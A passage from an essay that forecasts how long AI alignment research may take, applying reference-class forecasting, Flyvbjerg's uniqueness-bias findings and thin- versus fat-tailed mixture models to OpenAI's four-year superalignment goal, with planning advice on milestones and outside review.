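No one has clearly taken over the goal, either. OpenAI later dissolved its AGI Readiness team too, according to The Indian Express (*After superalignment and AGI Readiness, OpenAI shutters the mission alignment team*). In July 2026 it merged safety with research as its head of safety left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI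 preparedness team*).

If we treat the four years as a goal for the whole field, they run until July 2027, so the final deadline has not passed. The mid-2026 milestone has passed, and researchers seem to have met it only in part. Leike expected the wider AI industry to automate running experiments, and saw his team's job as automating the rest, such as deciding which experiments are worth running. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested in August 2026 could search for fixes, but people still chose the failures and the benchmarks.

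### A guess at how much of the work is done

Another way to get a baseline is to guess what share of the work is complete. One guess published in 2026 is about 10%, or perhaps 20% if we exclude the routine work that AI systems might soon do. It is openly a gut feeling, and it comes with a rough estimate that the field is growing by 20% a year.

Those two numbers imply a date. If the field has grown and keeps growing at 20% a year, the total work ever done also grows by 20% a year. Going from 10% to 100% means multiplying it by ten, which takes

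ln(10) / ln(1.2) ≈ 12.6 years

Starting from 20%, the answer is 8.8 years. The implied estimate is therefore about 9 to 13 years, or completion between 2035 and 2039.

The result depends heavily on how fast the field grows. If the field stayed at its present size, finishing would take around 50 years from the lower figure and more than 20 from the higher one. If the field began growing by 50% a year, finishing would take about six to eight years. The calculation also treats every person-year as equally useful. Soares would reject this because he thinks some of the work has to happen in sequence. Any figure for the share of the work already done also means little until somebody knows how much work there is in total.

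One baseline is a target whose team no longer exists, and the other is a guess. Both can still illustrate how a correction works, but any date calculated from them has the same weaknesses.

### Is alignment too unusual to compare with anything?

A forecaster might answer that no correction applies, because nobody has aligned a superintelligence and so no past projects are relevant. Managers of ordinary projects often make the same argument. In *Uniqueness Bias*, Flyvbjerg and colleagues asked the managers of 219 finished IT projects to rate from 1 to 10 how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others.

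Each extra rating point was associated with a cost overrun about five percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.7). The chance of an extreme overrun, which the researchers defined as 76% or more, was 37% for projects rated 10 and 1% for projects rated 1.

These percentages come from a curve fitted to the 167 projects with cost data. *The Uniqueness Trap* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025) presents the 37% as the share of top-rated projects that actually overran that far, but the original study calls it a predicted risk. The coefficients printed in that study give about 30%, but the contrast is large with either figure.

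A less publicised result matters more for forecasting time. Among the 108 projects with schedule data, the uniqueness rating had no significant link with delay (p = 0.52). The sample was small, but the study does not directly support the claim that projects that feel unique finish later.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. Managers gave their ratings after the projects had ended, so some may have called a project unique because it had gone badly. Flyvbjerg and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out. They point out that the ratings also correlated with features such as shifting requirements and design unknowns, which suggests the ratings reflect more than hindsight. But managers reported those features in the same interviews, so hindsight could have affected both answers.

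There is stronger evidence that managers exaggerate how unique their projects are. The researchers compared the 59 projects rated 7 or higher for uniqueness with 6,219 others, and for each of the 59 they found a similar earlier project in the same organisation or industry. One manager gave a 10 to the installation of a standard warehouse package in the Czech Republic, though his company had already installed the package at nearly 1,000 other sites.

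NASA's leaders took the same view of the Apollo programme. James Webb ran the agency for most of the 1960s, and in a 1969 book quoted by Flyvbjerg and colleagues, he criticised people who saw Apollo as exceptional, because hundreds of earlier spaceflights had already supplied the basic knowledge and technology. Crews could also rehearse much of the journey, and two crews orbited the Moon before anyone tried to land.

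But alignment may be a real exception. Webb thought the basic knowledge already existed, while OpenAI wrote in 2023 that current techniques would not scale to superintelligence and that alignment needed scientific breakthroughs. No project in the Oxford database involves a product that might work against its builders, or a failure that could prevent a second attempt.

Searching for precedents can't settle the matter, because a forecaster can always find one by describing the project broadly enough. Flyvbjerg and colleagues have asked hundreds of managers to name a truly unique project. The best suggestion was mobile texting, whose success nobody had predicted, but other participants objected that the telegraph and the fax machine came first. By that standard, alignment has plenty of precedents too. A forecaster needs a precedent that resembles alignment in the features that affect overruns.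 Since none of the 59 projects was truly unique, the study can't show how a truly unique one would turn out.

If alignment is an exception, it might go faster than any earlier project, because AI agents could do years of research in months. It might also take far longer, or never finish. A forecaster who can't use the reference class should therefore be less certain in both directions, but that is no reason to trust the original estimate.

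### A floor from easier projects

Sweden faced a similar problem in 2004, when a senior civil servant had to decide how much the nuclear industry should pay into a fund for dismantling its reactors and storing the waste. Dismantling would take decades and storage would last for centuries. No country had carried out a planned programme of this kind.

Consultants had estimated the cost of his project and the risk that it would cost more. He then read Flyvbjerg's figures for roads, railways, bridges and tunnels, and noticed that these ordinary projects carried more risk than the consultants had assigned to his. That made no sense to him, since people have built roads for centuries and usually finish them within ten years.

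The official asked Flyvbjerg for help, but Flyvbjerg first declined because he had no data on decommissioning. The official then proposed using the transport data as a floor, assuming the true risk was higher. The industry could start paying on that basis, and the government could adjust the payments as it learned more. This became national policy, and Flyvbjerg now tells the story as an example of his own uniqueness bias.

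Later data suggest the official was right about the direction, at least for storage. In the 2023 edition of the Oxford database, nuclear waste storage overran by 238% on average, compared with 16% for roads. But the floor was far below the actual figure.

The same reasoning works for alignment if we can find projects that almost everyone would expect to be more predictable. The table applies four delays reported in earlier sections to a four-year goal set in July 2023.

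| Projects used as a floor | Actual time ÷ planned time | When a four-year goal would be met |
|---|---|---|
| Public-sector IT, typical project | 1.24 | mid-2028 |
| Pressurised-water reactors, median | 1.4 | early 2029 |
| Aircraft and missiles of the 1950s, mean | 1.5 | mid-2029 |
| Software at a single company, mean | 2 | mid-2031 |

For the estimate of 9 to 13 years, the same ratios give roughly 11 to 16 years at the top of the table and 18 to 25 at the bottom.

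The figure for weapons is probably the best lower bound, because weapons designers mostly combined ideas that someone had already tested. All four figures are likely too low for open-ended research, since they leave out most projects that never finished.

AI agents could speed alignment up without lowering the floor, because the floor applies to the ratio between actual and estimated time, and an estimate can already include the agents' help. Similarly, SpaceX was much faster than NASA without being clearly better at predicting its own schedule.

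The Swedish government could raise the payments if the floor proved too low. Alignment researchers may lack that advantage, because a developer that allows too little time and so releases a dangerous system may not be able to correct the mistake.

### A worked example

A floor corrects for the typical delay but not the tail. To include the tail, a forecaster can combine a thin-tailed class with a fat-tailed one. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for alignment.

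Let X be the actual time divided by the estimate.

- In the thin class, X is lognormal with a median of 1 and σ = 0.1, so about 95% of projects take between 0.8 and 1.2 times as long as estimated.
- In the fat class, X is Pareto with a minimum of 1 and α = 1.5, so no project finishes early and half take more than about 1.6 times as long.

Let w be the probability that alignment belongs to the fat class. The chance that it takes longer than x times the estimate, for x of 1 or more, is

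P(X > x) = (1 − w) × P(X > x in the thin class) + w × x^(−1.5)

With equal weights (w = 50%), the chance of finishing within 1.5 times the estimate is about 73%. Nearly every project in the thin class would be finished by then, but only 46% of those in the fat class. The chance of taking more than four times the estimate is about 6%, all of it from the fat class.

Suppose the work is still unfinished at 1.2 times the estimate. This would happen to 76% of projects in the fat class and only 3.4% of those in the thin class, so it is about 22 times as likely if the fat class is the right one. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on the fat class by that ratio. Even odds become 22 to 1, which raises the weight on the fat class from 50% to about 96%. A forecaster who started at 10% would move to about 71%.

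The forecast changes a great deal as a result:

| With equal starting weights | Before work starts | Unfinished at 1.2 times the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of finishing by | 1.1 times the estimate | 1.9 times |
| 80% chance of finishing by | 1.8 times | 3.4 times |
| 90% chance of finishing by | 2.9 times | 5.4 times |
| Average | 2.0 times | 3.5 times |

With a four-year estimate, a slip of less than ten months would move the 90% date from about 12 years after the start to about 22. This is because the forecaster now puts more weight on the fat-tailed class, and within that class the expected total time grows in proportion to the time already spent, as the formula for a Pareto tail implies.

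### Which results survive other assumptions?

The strong reaction to a small delay comes partly from how I-beam-narrow the thin class is.

The table changes one assumption at a time. The last two columns show the weight on the fat class for a forecaster who started at 50% and for one who started at 10%.

| Assumption changed | Finished by 1.5 times | Unfinished at 4 times | Weight if unfinished at 1.2 times | Weight if unfinished at 2 times |
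|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 6% | 96% / 71% | over 99% / over 99% |
| Fat class has α = 2.3, as fitted to IT delays | 80% | 2% | 95% / 68% | over 99% / over 99% |
| Half of the fat class finishes on time | 86% | 3% | 92% / 55% | over 99% / over 99% |
| Thin class is wider (σ = 0.3) | 68% | 6% | 74% / 24% | 97% / 79% |
| Thin class usually runs 40% late | 61% | 6% | 45% / 8% | over 99% / over 99% |

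(The second and third columns use equal weights.)

The chance of a very long overrun is close to the weight on the fat class times the chance of such an overrun within that class, because the thin class adds almost nothing. A forecaster who gives the fat class only 10% still gets about a 1% chance that the work will take more than four times the estimate, which would be almost impossible under the thin class alone. The size of that chance depends on α, and nobody knows its value for alignment.

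The inference from a 20% delay depends much more on how late thin-tailed projects usually run. If they usually run 40% late, as the median reactor did, a 20% delay is normal and slightly lowers the probability that the project is fat-tailed. A delay is evidence of a fat tail only if it is longer than is usual for thin-tailed projects.

A delay of 100% is strong evidence in every row, but it is weaker if the original estimate was too optimistic. Kahneman's textbook took four times as long as planned, which was ordinary for a project of its kind. If alignment researchers are as optimistic as the textbook's authors were, their work could take twice as long as estimated without revealing anything about the tail.

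Every row assumes that the work eventually finishes. If there is a 10% chance that it never does, the chance that it is still unfinished at four times the estimate rises from 6% to about 16%.

### Who chooses the class?

People can pick whichever reference class gives the answer they want. An optimist can compare alignment to the repeated repair of language models, and a pessimist can compare it to a space probe. This choice can matter more than all the arithmetic that follows it. With a four-year estimate, the thin-tailed class gives a 90% chance of finishing within about 4.5 years, and the fat-tailed class within about 18.6.

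This is less of a problem for ordinary construction. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe reference class forecasting as checking how often comparable projects overran by a given amount. Planners first used it in 2004, for a mass transit project in Scotland, and people rarely dispute that one transit line resembles another. Disagreement about which class alignment belongs to is largely disagreement about alignment itself. Many entries in the last section's feature table are marked "disputed" for this reason, and the table can't be converted into a weight.

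People can also choose a mixture's weights to suit themselves, but a mixture makes their disagreement easier to examine. *The Uniqueness Trap* recommends noise audits, in which several people judge the same case separately and then compare answers. If their weights on the fat-tailed class ranged from 10% to 90%, the probabilities they gave for exceeding four times the estimate would range from about 1% to 11%, and a reader could see how much of the forecast is opinion.

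It also helps to settle on the classes and weights before calculating any dates, ideally with someone who has no stake in the result. After that, Bayes' rule determines how each delay changes the weights, so a forecaster can't quietly switch to a more favorable class when the work falls behind.

### Splitting alignment into parts

When a project has no close precedent, Flyvbjerg and colleagues advise breaking it into parts that have one. A project leader at a large bank told them that his teams did this with programmes that had seemed unique. For example, a team about to move a system to new software would ask people who had made such a move before.

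Alignment could be divided in a similar way. There is a short record of repairing known failures, but almost none of judging whether a model is safe when no clear test exists, or of showing that a method still works on a much more capable system. A forecaster could reasonably give the first part a thin tail and the other two fat ones.

If every part is necessary, the slowest one sets the finishing date, so averaging them would be a mistake. The table compares several arrangements, using the same two classes and assuming the parts are independent.

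| Arrangement | Finished by 1.5 times | Unfinished at 4 times |
|---|---|---|
| One project with a 20% weight on the fat class | 89% | 2.5% |
| Five necessary parts at once, one of them fat | 46% | 12.5% |
| Five necessary parts at once, two of them fat | 21% | 23% |
| One fat part among five, planned to take half as long as the others | 81% | 4% |
| One fat part among five, with two approaches, either of which is enough | 70% | 1.6% |

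In the first two rows the fat class makes up a fifth of the total, but the results are very different. When one of five necessary parts has a fat tail, so does the whole project. Rapid progress on the other four would make the project look nearly complete but would barely change the finishing date.

The last row is more encouraging because either of two independent approaches would be enough, so the project runs late only if both do. The probabilities of each running late multiply, so x^(−1.5) becomes x^(−3), a much thinner tail. The benefit shrinks if both approaches depend on the same unsolved problem, which is a real risk if copies of one AI model develop both.

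### Planning with a fat tail

A planner who gives even a modest weight to the fat class should look at high percentiles, because the median hardly reflects the risk. In the equal mixture, the median is only 11% above the estimate, while the 90% point is almost three times the estimate. An Olympic host can respond by setting aside more money, but alignment researchers can't add years if someone else decides when superintelligence arrives. They can start the least predictable parts first and fund several different approaches to them. A developer can also make release depend on the evidence for safety instead of a date.

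Much of the extra preparation may prove unnecessary, because the equal mixture gives an even chance that the thin-tailed class is right and the work finishes close to schedule. Whether the preparation is still worthwhile depends on how bad an early release would be. It is easier to justify when the release is a first superintelligence than when developers can fix a fault in the next model.

Planners can learn from early delays only if they keep comparing progress with the original schedule. The National Ignition Facility finished on time by its last revised schedule, although construction took twice as long as first planned. If an alignment team replaces its target whenever it falls behind, it will never appear late, and it won't be able to use the delays to improve its estimate of how long the work will take.

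Milestones provide the evidence sooner. Under Leike's plan, the first check came after two years instead of four. Someone outside the company should judge whether the team has met each milestone. Leike told Filan that it is easy to convince yourself of things you have an incentive to believe, and that a company's own alignment team is too close to the company to audit it.

A team can also decide in advance how it will respond to a delay. If it estimated four years, it might respond to a ten-month slip by reviewing the plan, since ordinary optimism could explain the delay. If the work was still unfinished after eight years, the team would assume a fat tail, unless similar research usually took that long, and plan for a finish that could be many years away.
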